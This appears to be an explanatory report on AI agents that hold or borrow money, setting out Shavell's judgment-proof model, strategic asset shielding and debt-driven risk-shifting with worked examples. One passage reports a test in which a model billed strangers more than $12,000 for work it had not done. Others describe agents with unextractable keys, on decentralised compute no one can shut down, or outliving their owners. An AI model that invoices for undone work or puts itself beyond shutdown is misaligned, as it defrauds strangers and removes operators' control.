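# Leverage, limited liability and risk-taking by AI agents that hold resources

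## How an AI agent comes to hold money, and who loses when it fails

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. For instance, an agent with $100 to spend might compare ten suppliers, pay one of them $80 and then follow up on the delivery. Agents now pay bills, place trades, borrow and make contracts, mostly with money that belongs to someone else. Economists predict that a person who gambles with other people's money, keeping the gains but bearing only part of the losses, will take too much risk. The question here is whether an AI agent that can spend or borrow, and that loses little itself, will do the same.

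The answer depends on what "loses little itself" means for a program, and on who bears the loss instead. Both depend on how the agent got the money.

### Terms

Most agents have an operator and a developer. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and gives it a task and money, such as a shopkeeper who puts $1,000 in an account and tells the agent to buy stock. The developer is the company that trained the model the agent runs on. It might collect $20 a month from the shopkeeper whether the $1,000 grows or is lost.

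Leverage is the size of a position divided by the holder's own money in it. At 5x, a holder with $10 borrows $40 to take a $50 position. The $10 is the holder's own stake, or equity, which is the part of the money at risk that the decision-maker loses first. If the position falls to $42, the stake shrinks to $2, while the lender's $40 remains intact. Liquidation is the forced closing of a leveraged position when losses have nearly used up the holder's own stake. A trading platform might sell this position at $41, leaving the holder $1 after the loan is repaid.

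Limited liability caps what a party can lose, so that losses beyond the cap fall on others. The cap can come from company law or from an empty bank account. Suppose the price drops so fast that the platform can sell the $50 position for only $35, a loss of $15. If the holder owes nothing beyond the $10 stake, the holder loses $10 and someone else loses the other $5.

Unlike the textbook trader, who trades with their own money, an AI agent picks the trade, but the $10 at stake belongs to the operator.

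### Three arrangements, and where $1,000 goes

The simplest arrangement is delegated access, where a user gives an agent access to an account the user already has. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that large US banks were complaining about customers doing this, often by giving a username and password to an agent the bank had never vetted. The user is then the operator. If the agent spends $1,000 on worthless goods, the operator loses the $1,000 and the seller keeps it.

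Banks have begun to put this in writing. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo told customers that, from 24 November, requests made through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for all of a human delegate's actions in the account, "including those you did not want or intend".

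Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, points out that the clause applies only as far as the law allows. Regulation E, a federal rule, caps a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers at $50 if the consumer reports them promptly, but the cap does not cover business accounts. Where it applied, the customer would lose $50 of the $1,000 and the bank could lose the other $950. It is hard to say whether a transfer counts as unauthorised when the customer gave the agent access, and Wells Fargo has plainly drafted its terms so that it would not. Albu (2026), in *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, reported that two other banks are limiting agents' access. Citigroup does not let outside agents log in or carry out transactions, and Bank of America is restricting them while it works out who is ultimately liable for a payment that an AI authorised.

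If the agent puts the $1,000 on the operator's credit card, the operator still owes it, and the card company loses only what it fails to collect.

A crypto wallet is different because no bank stands between the money and whoever has the private key, a long secret number used to authorise transfers. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, distinguishes delegated execution, where an agent acts on authority someone else has granted, from autonomous signing, where the agent authorises transactions itself. Algithami describes the key as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has it controls the money, and notes that nobody can undo a transfer once it is final. For these reasons, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls the ordinary private key a poor fit for agents and recommends authority that the operator can cap and revoke.

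Some operators instead give up access to their agent's keys. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), sealed hardware lets an agent generate keys that nobody can extract, including the deployer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a wallet does not free an agent from human control as long as people can shut down the model or the servers it relies on. This argument is weaker for an agent that buys its computing from a decentralised network, where no single person can shut down the servers.

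Suppose a wallet contains $200 of the operator's money and $800 of borrowed money, all in one token, for 5x leverage. If the token's price falls slowly, the lending platform liquidates the position while it is still worth a little over $800, so the operator loses nearly $200 and the lender loses nothing. If the price falls to zero between price updates, the operator loses $200 and the lender loses $800. Because the wallet is pseudonymous, the lender may not know whom to pursue for the debt. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino, 2025) lists pseudonymity among the properties that make crypto riskier than other money in an agent's hands.

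An agent can start without the operator's $200. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024 whose agents have their own wallets and issue tokens to pay for their own running. The buyers of the tokens put up the money, and they lose it if the agent fails. Counterparties can lose too. If an agent takes $1,000 from a customer for goods that never arrive, the customer has to find someone to sue, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that the people behind the agent may be "out of jurisdiction, dead, judgment-proof, or difficult to locate". (Judgment-proof means unable to pay in full for harm one is legally liable for.) Some agents may have no accountable person behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises this possibility for agents that someone sets up to act on their own behalf and for agents that outlive their owners.

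The arrangement closest to the economists' own examples is a company in which an agent makes the decisions. Stanciuc reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (2026) that Skyfall AI bought three businesses and has its system Steve-001 run them. One business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase.

If a limited company holds $200 of its owners' money and loses $1,000, the owners lose only $200, and the company's creditors lose the other $800. A bank that lent to the company knew it was taking a risk and could have charged for it or asked for collateral. A supplier who delivered on credit could at least have refused. But if the company owes the $1,000 in damages to a stranger the agent harmed, the stranger collects $200 and loses the other $800 without ever having agreed to take the risk.

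An AI agent can quickly expose strangers to losses. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, a computer, and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Within 72 hours, one model, Qwen 3.8, had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The lab voided the invoices at once. If some recipients had paid and the agent had spent the money, a business that began with $300 probably could not have refunded them.

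Developers have so far not borne these losses, though a court could hold them liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes one developer's warning to investors that it may face claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

### What it would mean for the agent to lose

None of the $1,000 was the agent's own money, because the agent has none. Under current US law, an AI wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability, as PYMNTS explained in *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), relying on a law firm's analysis. So no agent in the US bears a loss in the sense of owning less afterwards. An agent that controls the only key to a wallet comes close in practice, but it still has no legal title to the money. The law could change. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses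 giving agents legal personhood, which would require them to have assets that a court could seize.

An agent might also bear a loss by being able to do less afterwards. If it starts with $1,000, loses $900 and gets no refill, it can spend only $100. Some deployed agents face this limit, such as those on Spore.fun, which can go extinct if they cannot cover their costs. The limit is much weaker for an agent with access to its user's bank account, which the next salary payment tops up, and even agents with a fixed budget often have their largest expense covered. In an earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent had $350 in cash but unlimited use of the model it ran on, so spending the cash could not reduce how long it could work. In the lab's test of seven models, running the models cost around $2,800, compared with $360 in real-world transactions.

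A shrinking balance also restrains an AI agent only if its training or instructions have made it act to protect that balance. A human trader, by contrast, has reasons to care about losing the means to trade. The size of an agent's account does not show whether the agent will try to protect it.

The remaining sense concerns training. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives each of a model's attempts at a task a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the task is to trade in a simulated market and the score is profit, a simulated loss of $1,000 lowers the reward and changes the model, although nobody loses any money. In deployment, the money is usually real and there is no score. A live loss could still affect the model later if the developer trained it on records of what its agents did. Hadfield and Koh expect a similar loop, in which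 agents generate data as they work and the data improve the agents. It is not publicly known whether any developer now lets customers' losses lower a training reward.

Agents deployed today cannot lose money as owners do. Those with a finite budget and no refill can lose the capacity to act. Agents can receive a lower reward in training, but not for live losses, as far as anyone outside the developers can tell. The economists' prediction therefore applies directly to operators, who own things and can lose them, and who choose which agent to run, with what instructions and how much borrowed money. It applies to the agent only by analogy, if training has produced behaviour like that of someone who keeps gains and escapes losses. Even then the analogy needs caution, since Hadfield and Koh stress that a developer who trains an agent towards a goal cannot be sure what the agent is optimising.

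### Excessive risk, bad luck and plain error

A risk is excessive here if, at the moment of choice, the gains and losses of everyone affected, weighted by their probability, add up to less than zero. How the risk later turns out does not change whether it was excessive.

Suppose an agent has $200 from its operator and $800 from a lender, and is considering spending all of it on goods to resell. There is a 50% chance that the goods bring a $600 profit and a 50% chance that they prove worthless. This example ignores interest and assumes that the lender can claim nothing beyond the $1,000.

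Everyone together: ½ × $600 − ½ × $1,000 = −$200

The operator: ½ × $600 − ½ × $200 = +$200

The lender: ½ × $0 − ½ × $800 = −$400

The purchase is a bad idea that pays the operator on average. It remains excessive if the goods sell and everybody goes home happy.

Now change the odds, so that the agent makes $300 nine times in ten and loses everything the tenth time. The total is 0.9 × $300 − 0.1 × $1,000, or +$170. If the tenth case comes up, the lender is out $800 just as before, but this was bad luck. (A cautious lender might still have refused. The test looks only at averages, and reasonable people also mind how far the outcomes spread.)

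The total loss across everyone affected is harder to calculate for trades than for goods. When an agent loses $1,000 on a bet against another trader, most of the money goes to the winner, whose gain also counts in the total. The group as a whole loses the fees, the cost of forced sales, and any damage that follows when a lender or customer goes unpaid. The total loss can therefore be close to zero even when the trade ruins a lender.

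An agent can also lose money through plain error, which is not a gamble because nobody weighed a gain against a loss. For example, an operator asks for $100 of stock, but the agent misreads the amount and orders $1,000 worth. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agents on blockchains, lists misread intentions of this kind as a source of financial loss. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) makes a similar point about users who hand over their capital in advance and so carry the risk that the agent botches the job. Capped losses can still influence an operator's earlier decision to let an error-prone agent run without checks. That decision is itself a risk, so the test applies to it.

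Reports of how agents performed rarely show whether a loss came from foolish bets, a sensible attempt that failed, or incompetence. In Bottleneck Labs' earlier test, the agent's balance fell from $350.00 to $250.50 in 24 hours, with no new revenue and five new users. Any of the three could explain that result. Telling them apart would require knowing the odds the agent faced each time it spent money, and those odds are not available in a live business.

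## Why someone who cannot pay for harm takes too little care

If a company's AI agent does $100,000 of harm to a stranger and the company owns $30,000, the stranger can collect at most $30,000. The company's owner therefore has less reason to prevent the accident, because the stranger would bear the other $70,000 of the loss.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out when people who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care. His model also applies to the operators of AI agents.

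### Shavell's model

Someone runs an activity that might cause an accident, and can make the accident less likely by taking care. The model has four quantities:

- x is the cost of care, in dollars.
- p(x) is the probability of an accident. It falls as x rises, but each extra dollar of care reduces it by less than the dollar before.
- h is the harm if the accident happens.
- y is what the person owns, which is less than h.

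Care is efficient when it minimises the cost to everyone together, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

More care lowers this total as long as another dollar of it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Care is at the efficient level when another dollar prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. In symbols, −p′(x)h = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the probability of harm for each extra dollar of care.

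Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Someone who could pay all of h would bear the whole of x + p(x)h, and so would choose the efficient level of care. But someone who owns only y can lose only y. If they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, they minimise a smaller sum:

x + p(x)y

Someone whose assets y are smaller than the harm h they might cause will increase their spending on care, x, only until −p′(x)y = 1, where p(x) is the probability of harm. They therefore take less care than if they could pay for all of h, and if y is small enough they take none. A bigger court award would not help, because they already cannot pay the full amount. Shavell notes that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

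### A precaution worth $2,000

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent to place orders and send bills. Each year there is a 5% chance that the agent does $100,000 of harm to strangers. The owner could cut the chance to 1% by checking the agent's work, which would take time worth $2,000. Checking is worth doing because it lowers the expected harm from $5,000 to $1,000, a reduction of $4,000 for $2,000 of time.

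Under strict liability, an owner who skips the checking expects to pay 5% of y. An owner who checks bears the $2,000 and still expects to pay 1% of y. Checking is the cheaper choice for the owner only if:

$2,000 + 0.01y < 0.05y, which means y > $50,000

Under a negligence rule, someone who takes the care that the law requires pays nothing, even if an accident happens. If courts require the checking, an owner who does it bears only the $2,000, so it is the cheaper choice if:

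$2,000 < 0.05y, which means y > $40,000

| What the owner can lose | Expected cost of skipping the check | Expected cost of checking, strict liability | Expected cost of checking, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $1,500 | $2,300 | $2,000 |
| $45,000 | $2,250 | $2,450 | $2,000 |
| $60,000 | $3,000 | $2,600 | $2,000 |

The rules have different effects because checking removes the owner's payment altogether under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. An owner with $45,000 therefore checks under negligence but not under strict liability, while an owner with $30,000 does not check under either rule.

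This advantage of negligence depends on what counts as causing the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a careless person can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. In the example, one accident in five would have happened despite the checking. If the careless owner pays only for the other four, the expected payment falls from 5% of y to 4%, and the threshold returns to $50,000.

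Shavell also assumes that care takes effort rather than money. If the owner instead pays an outside reviewer from the company's account, victims can no longer claim that money. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, building on work by Beard, explain that this acts as a subsidy to care and can even lead to too much care. Suppose a company with $90,000 faces a 50% chance of doing $100,000 of harm and can pay $10,000 to cut the chance to 41%. The spending is wasteful because it prevents only $9,000 of expected harm, but it lowers the company's own expected cost from $45,000 to $42,800, because an accident would now take only the remaining $80,000. The subsidy has little effect when accidents are rare. In the checking example, it moves the strict-liability threshold only from $50,000 to $49,500.

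### Running the agent when nobody should

An owner with few assets may also run an agent that should not run at all. With checking, the agent in the example costs society $3,000 a year, including $2,000 of the owner's time and $1,000 of expected harm. It is worth running only if it brings in more than that.

Under strict liability, an owner with $30,000 would skip the checking and expect to pay $1,500 in compensation, so they would run the agent whenever it brought in more than $1,500. If it brings in $2,000, the owner gains $500 on average, while the strangers lose $3,500 on average even after compensation. The total is an average loss of $3,000, which makes this an excessive risk in the sense defined earlier.

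A negligence rule leaves this problem in place and extends it to rich owners. An owner who does the checking pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they profit from running the agent whenever it brings in more than $2,000, even though the true cost is $3,000. Shavell's conclusion that negligence weakens the judgment-proof problem therefore applies to how carefully people act, but not to how much risky activity they take on.

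### Why an agent that maximises an average would not insure

An insurer could pay for harm that the owner cannot, but Shavell proved that a risk-neutral party with assets below the possible harm will not buy liability insurance, even at a fair price.

The owner in the earlier example has $30,000 and a 5% chance of doing $100,000 of harm. A fair premium for full cover is $5,000, but without insurance the owner expects to lose only $1,500. The other $3,500 would pay for losses that the owner would never have borne. A smaller policy is no better. With $40,000 of cover, which costs $2,000, the owner would have $68,000 after an accident and would still lose all of it to the victim.

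Some risk-averse people do insure, because they would accept less wealth on average to avoid ruin. Shavell showed that, if the chance of harm is fixed, risk-averse people buy full cover once their assets pass a critical level. That level depends on how much they dislike risk. For someone whose satisfaction rises with the square root of their wealth, it is about $51,300 in this example, so such an owner with $60,000 would pay the $5,000 premium.

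An AI agent making that decision for the same company, and aiming to maximise average profit, would compare the $5,000 premium with an expected loss of $3,000 and decline the cover. The owner's fear of ruin also protected strangers, and that protection disappears when the owner hands the decision to an agent without the same fear. Whether real agents behave this way depends on their training and instructions. Owners may not be risk-averse either. Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* argues that a parent company is often close to risk-neutral, because it can spread its risks over many subsidiaries. The same would be true of an operator with a hundred small companies, each running one agent. Shavell returned in 2005 to the separate question of whether the law should make such parties insure.

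### Keeping assets out of victims' reach

So far we have treated y as fixed, but an owner can also choose it. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) begins with New York taxis in the 1990s. Each cab needed a medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Many owners had borrowed so much against their medallions that victims who won in court found little left to collect. Owners of large fleets often divided them among companies that held two or three medallions each. Taxi and livery accidents rose by 41% in that decade, although this alone does not show that shielding assets caused the increase.

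The method works because a lender with security over an asset collects before accident victims do. In Che and Spier's example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and the business is certain to earn another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Taking care requires effort worth $18 and cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, which prevents $100 of expected harm.

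If the entrepreneur borrows only the $300, the lender takes the medallion after an accident and the victims get the $200 of earnings. The entrepreneur therefore has $200 to lose. Care saves 10% of that, or $20, which is more than the $18 it costs. But the entrepreneur can also borrow a further $200 against the earnings and spend it straight away. Lenders then have first claim on everything the business owns, so the entrepreneur has nothing to lose and takes no care, and victims collect nothing. The lenders have no reason to object or charge more, because they are repaid whether or not there is an accident.

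In the full model, a firm facing no restrictions borrows up to its entire value and takes no care, even if it could otherwise have paid for all the harm it might do.

Paying victims before lenders would remove the reason to borrow too much, but it would also make the medallion loan more expensive. The lender could now lose money, so it would charge about 11% interest. That would leave the entrepreneur with $167 to lose instead of $200, so taking care would save only $16.70, less than the $18 it costs. Che and Spier therefore prefer to let lenders collect first up to a limit, here the $300 price of the medallion, and to rank any further debt behind the victims.

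A business run by an AI agent may not need any of this, since it can rent its model and computers and may own almost nothing, as in Bottleneck Labs' test of seven models. If the business does own something valuable, its owner could put that asset in a parent company and rent it to the company that runs the agent. Che and Spier say their model also covers this arrangement. An owner could also move each day's profits to another account. Hansmann and Kraakman note that withdrawing capital before victims make their claims weakens the incentive to take care in much the same way as debt does.

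### Defendants whom nobody finds

An owner with plenty of money may still not pay for harm if victims never find out whom to sue. Summers analysed this in 1983 as the "disappearing defendant" problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish it from the judgment-proof problem, which economists had often treated as the same thing. Limited assets cap what the owner pays, whereas a chance of escape reduces every expected payment by the same proportion.

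In the checking example, a rich owner whom victims find half the time expects to pay an average of $50,000 for each $100,000 accident. An owner who has only $50,000 but whom victims always find expects to pay the same amount, so both have the same reason to check.

Limited wealth and a chance of escaping liability have different effects when care makes accidents smaller instead of rarer. Suppose a limit on the agent's spending would reduce the harm from $100,000 to $60,000. The owner with $50,000 loses everything in both cases, so he gains nothing from the limit. The rich owner, who escapes liability half the time, expects to pay $30,000 instead of $50,000, so the limit saves him $20,000 per accident on average. A court could double the damages to make up for the defendants who escape, but this would not affect an owner who already loses everything.

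An operator who runs an agent from a pseudonymous wallet with little in it has little to lose and is hard to trace. If the wallet holds $50,000 and victims trace its owner half the time, the owner expects to lose $25,000 per accident, and the $2,000 check saves the owner only $1,000 in expected losses.

### Do companies split up to escape liability?

These models show what a calculating owner would do. To see whether real owners behave this way, economists have mostly studied companies that handle dangerous substances.

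Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that exposes people to hazards whose effects appear only years later. A large company can try to avoid liability by handing this work to a small one, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill. Using regressions on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, they concluded that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, likewise found more production by small firms in industries where workers' exposure to hazardous materials created legal risk.

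There are several reasons to doubt the 20% figure. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the new firms were independent rather than subsidiaries of larger ones. More seriously, liability can bring in small firms even if every firm can pay in full. Hamilton (1998) showed in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* that if stricter liability raises costs more steeply at larger outputs, existing firms will produce less, which can leave room for new ones. The firms in that model take efficient care, so a rise in the number of small firms is not by itself evidence of evasion. A count of firms also does not show that they caused more harm.

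By contrast, the major oil companies began to carry more of their crude in US waters themselves after federal and state governments greatly expanded liability for spills, Brooks (2002) found in *Liability and Organizational Choice*. The governments expanded liability after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Industry observers had predicted that large companies would leave shipping to operators with rusty tankers and few assets.

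Brooks's explanation is that a court may make the large company pay the damages its contractor cannot. A contractor with few assets also takes less care, which makes accidents more likely. In Brooks's example, an accident does $1,000 of damage and the contractor has $500. Hiring the contractor is worthwhile only if the chance that the large company must pay the rest is below 70%. If the damage is $2,000, that chance must be below about 57%. Greater liability can therefore make contracting out less attractive, as long as courts can make the large company pay for the contractor's accidents.

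*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares toxic releases across US states that introduced strict liability for polluters at different times. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that a state's pollution record influences which rule it adopts. Small firms may have specialised in the riskier processes, but the number of small firms did not necessarily grow. These results fit Shavell's account better than they fit the 20% figure, because liability reduced releases overall while firms with less to lose may have taken on more of the risky work.

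### Parent companies and toxic waste

The closest test of Shavell's prediction comes from a court ruling that reduced what some parent companies could lose. Under the US law known as Superfund, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. If a subsidiary could not afford the clean-up, some federal appeals courts made the parent pay when it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. Other courts protected parents more strongly. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that control of the subsidiary was not enough. After that, a parent generally had to pay only if it had operated the polluting plant itself or had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

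The ruling changed the rules in some parts of the country but much less in others, where courts already protected parent companies. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to compare plants before and after the ruling. Their data run from 1994 to 2003 and cover 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants that belonged to the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so that changes affecting all of a company's plants or all plants using a chemical would not distort the result.

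Where parents gained protection, plants increased the toxic waste they released into the ground by 5–9% relative to other plants over the next five years. They also cut back on pollution-reducing changes to their production process, such as modifying equipment, by 15–17%. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment, so the plants appear to have taken less care over the same amount of activity. This is only one of the two effects in Shavell's model. The increase in toxic releases was concentrated among financially weaker subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

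One weakness of the data is that plants report their own emissions, although the government audits the reports and can punish false ones. Nearly 85% of the observations show no ground emissions, so the result depends on a minority of plants. Some of the increase could also reflect weaker enforcement, because the ruling may have made regulators less willing to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency. Subsidiaries' credit scores worsened after the ruling, but the estimated rise in closures was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

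An increase of 5–9% is also far smaller than one might expect from the worked example, in which an owner with too few assets stops checking altogether. One reason may be that other federal waste rules still applied to operating plants, regardless of how much their parent companies could lose. The operator of an AI agent may face fewer such rules, so the direction of the effect is a better guide to what operators will do than its size.

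## How borrowing rewards risk

Unlike accident victims, lenders can protect themselves before anything goes wrong, but borrowing still gives people a reason to gamble. A lender that raises its interest rate to protect itself can make the gamble more attractive.

### A safe project and a risky one

Suppose an operator puts $10 into an AI agent's account and borrows another $90 at no interest, for leverage of 10x. The lender can claim only what the account contains. The agent must put the whole $100 into one of two projects. The safe project returns $104. The risky project returns either $130 or $60 with equal probability, for an average of $95.

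| | Project returns | Borrower keeps | Lender gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $104 | $14 | $90 |
| Risky, good outcome | $130 | $40 | $90 |
| Risky, bad outcome | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Risky, on average | $95 | $20 | $75 |

The risky project turns $100 into $95 on average, so it is an excessive risk as defined earlier. But the operator, who is the borrower, expects $20 from it and only $14 from the safe project. The lender expects to lose $15 on the risky project. An agent that does exactly what is best for its operator will choose it.

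This is risk-shifting, which means choosing a riskier option because lenders or others bear part of its losses. An operator who put up the whole $100 would compare $104 with $95 and choose the safe project. In this example, the operator prefers the risky project once their own stake falls below $22. Rules that set a minimum stake are based on this reasoning.

Jensen and Meckling (1976) showed in *Theory of the Firm* that an owner's gain from switching to a riskier project equals the value taken from lenders minus the value the switch destroys. Here the switch takes $15 from the lender and destroys $9 ($104 minus $95), which leaves the operator $6 better off. A project can therefore be quite wasteful and still appeal to the borrower. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a very small stake.

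### The own stake as an option

Let W be what the project returns and D the debt. The borrower's payoff is:

max(W − D, 0)

The borrower keeps whatever remains after repaying the debt, or nothing if the project returns less than the debt. The payoff can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit.

A wider gap between the project's good and bad outcomes can benefit the borrower even if the average return stays at $95. A certain $95 leaves the borrower $5. Equal chances of $100 and $90 also leave $5 on average, because the lender still gets its $90 in both cases. After that, the borrower keeps each further dollar added to the good outcome, and the lender loses each further dollar taken from the bad one. Each such change gains the borrower 50 cents on average and loses the lender 50 cents. With equal chances of $110 and $80, the borrower expects $10, and with $130 and $60, the borrower expects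 $20.

A call option has the same kind of payoff. It gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. The borrower effectively has the right to buy the finished project from the lender for $90, and will use it if the project is worth $130 but not if it is worth $60. Merton's *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974) applied option theory to company debt, and Jensen and Meckling relied on his result that the owners' stake becomes more valuable as the possible outcomes spread out.

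In an interview with Mitchell (2004) in *Model Mind*, Merton said that anyone who makes a risky loan is also guaranteeing the value of the borrower's assets. In the example, the guarantee costs the lender $15 on average, and an interest-free loan earns nothing to cover that cost.

Jensen and Meckling warn that the standard option formulas assume that total value does not depend on the amount of debt. That assumption fails when debt leads the owner to pick a worse project. The calculations above do not rely on it, but they do assume a risk-neutral borrower. A borrower whose satisfaction rose with the square root of their money, and who had no wealth outside the project, would prefer the certain $14.

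Greater loyalty to the owner does not solve the problem, because the owner gains from the risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers gave bank shareholders more say over managers' pay and had banks pay managers partly in deferred shares. ECGI (2026), a European corporate governance research institute, published an argument that these reforms increased risk-taking because they tied managers more closely to shareholders, who can shift losses to creditors and taxpayers. An AI agent that served its operator perfectly would be in the same position as those managers.

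### What a lender charges when it expects the gamble

A lender that expects the operator to choose the risky project will ask for more than $90 back. It will recover only $60 half the time, so to break even it must collect $120 the other half:

½ × $120 + ½ × $60 = $90

The safe project now leaves the borrower nothing, because it returns less than $120. The risky project leaves $10 half the time, or $5 on average. If the lender could have relied on the safe choice, it would have accepted a repayment of $90, and the borrower would have kept $14. The borrower is $9 worse off, which is the value the risky project destroys. Nobody should take this loan, since the borrower would give up $10 to get back $5 on average.

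Jensen and Meckling likewise concluded that, in companies, the owner bears the cost of the switch when lenders foresee it. Other economists divide the cost differently. *On Defining the Agency Costs of Debt* reports that Barnea, Haugen and Senbet argued in 1981 that it falls on lenders, because it affects how much debt companies supply. It also reports that Roberts and Viscione argued in 1984 that owners and lenders share the cost once taxes are taken into account. Unlike a lender, a stranger whom an agent harms has no chance to ask for $120.

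A borrower who would lose from the lender's suspicion has a reason to promise good behaviour, if the lender can believe the promise. In the example, a guarantee that the agent will choose the safe project is worth up to $4 to the operator, who would then expect $14 instead of keeping $10. Companies offer such guarantees through audited accounts and covenants (conditions in a loan contract, such as limits on dividends or further borrowing).

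Covenants are hard to make complete because, as Jensen and Meckling point out, they would have to cover most of what a business does, and lenders would almost have to run the company themselves. A lender to an AI agent might need less extensive covenants if it could set a hard limit on what the agent may buy, meaning a cap that software outside the model enforces. This would work only if the operator could not remove the limit or move the money to another agent.

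### Why charging more can attract worse risks

In the last example, the lender knew how risky the loan was. Lenders often don't know this, and then charging a higher interest rate can leave them with less money. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) gives two reasons for this.

A higher interest rate changes who borrows. Suppose nine operators in ten have access only to the safe project and the tenth only to the risky one. Each has $10 and needs to borrow $90, and the lender cannot tell them apart. An operator borrows only if the project will leave it with at least its $10 stake on average after repayment.

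If the lender asks for $94, everyone borrows. The lender collects $94 from each safe operator and an average of $77 from the risky one, for an overall average of $92.30 per loan. If it asks for $95, the safe operators would be left with only $9, so they don't borrow. The lender then lends only to risky operators and collects an average of $77.50 on each $90 loan. Asking for more would not prevent a loss, because risky operators will accept a repayment of at most $110, and even then the lender averages only $85.

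The other reason is that a higher rate changes what the same borrower does. Suppose an operator has $25, borrows $75, and can choose either project.

| Repayment due | Borrower expects from safe | Borrower expects from risky | Lender expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | $29 | $27.50 | $75 |
| $78 | $26 | $26 | $78, if the borrower chooses safe |
| $80 | $24 | $25 | $70 |

The borrower always pays an extra dollar of interest under the safe project, but only half the time under the risky one, because the bad outcome leaves only $60 to repay the lender. Each increase in interest therefore makes the risky project relatively more attractive. If the lender asks for $80 instead of $78, the borrower switches to the risky project and the lender receives $8 less on average.

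The lender may therefore do best to keep its rate at $78 and turn some applicants away, even when they offer to pay more. Economists call this credit rationing. An offer to pay more is a bad sign because the applicants most willing to accept a high rate are those who expect to repay least often. Stiglitz and Weiss claim only that rationing can happen under plausible conditions.

Other economists found that the result depends on the type of finance. Stiglitz (1995), in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets with Adverse Selection*, acknowledges work by Cho and by De Meza and Webb, who showed that rationing would disappear from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs sold shares instead of borrowing. Suppose an investor puts up the $90 in return for 90% of whatever the project brings in. The operator's 10% is worth $10.40 with the safe project and an average of $9.50 with the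 risky one, so the operator chooses the safe one. The incentive to gamble comes from the fixed repayment, and an agent can handle other people's money without it. (Selling shares has its own difficulties. In models with different assumptions, investors may ration that kind of money too.)

### Future earnings that bankruptcy would destroy

If the project in the example fails, the borrower is left with nothing but has no further losses to fear. Most businesses, however, also hope to earn money next year, and bankruptcy can prevent that.

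Let F be the value of those future earnings, and suppose that the borrower loses them by failing to repay. The safe project is now worth 14 + F to the borrower, and the risky one 20 + ½F, because the business survives only half the time. The safe project is better if:

14 + F > 20 + ½F, which means F > $12

A future worth more than $12 therefore restores the safe choice, although the debt and the projects have not changed.

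Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American banks became riskier. The US government insured deposits for a fixed premium, so a bank paid the same whatever risks it took, and insured depositors had little reason to demand higher interest from riskier banks. The system still worked well for most of its first fifty years, and major problems appeared only in the early 1980s. Keeley argued that growing competition had made a bank's charter, its licence to operate, less valuable, so banks had less to lose by holding riskier assets and less capital. He found that falling charter values were associated with greater risk, although later studies of this link have given mixed results.

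Future earnings protect lenders least when a borrower is already in trouble. Suppose the operator has lost $8 and has $92 left, still owes $90, and can choose between the same two projects with the same percentage returns as before. The safe project would leave the operator with $5.68, and the risky one with an average of $14.80. Future earnings would now have to be worth more than $18.24 to prevent the gamble, and a struggling business's future earnings are probably worth less than before.

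An operator with a known name and regular customers may well have more than $12 of future business for every $10 at stake. An operator who runs an agent from a pseudonymous wallet can default and open another wallet the next day, losing little beyond the stake.

### What bankers did when they had more to lose

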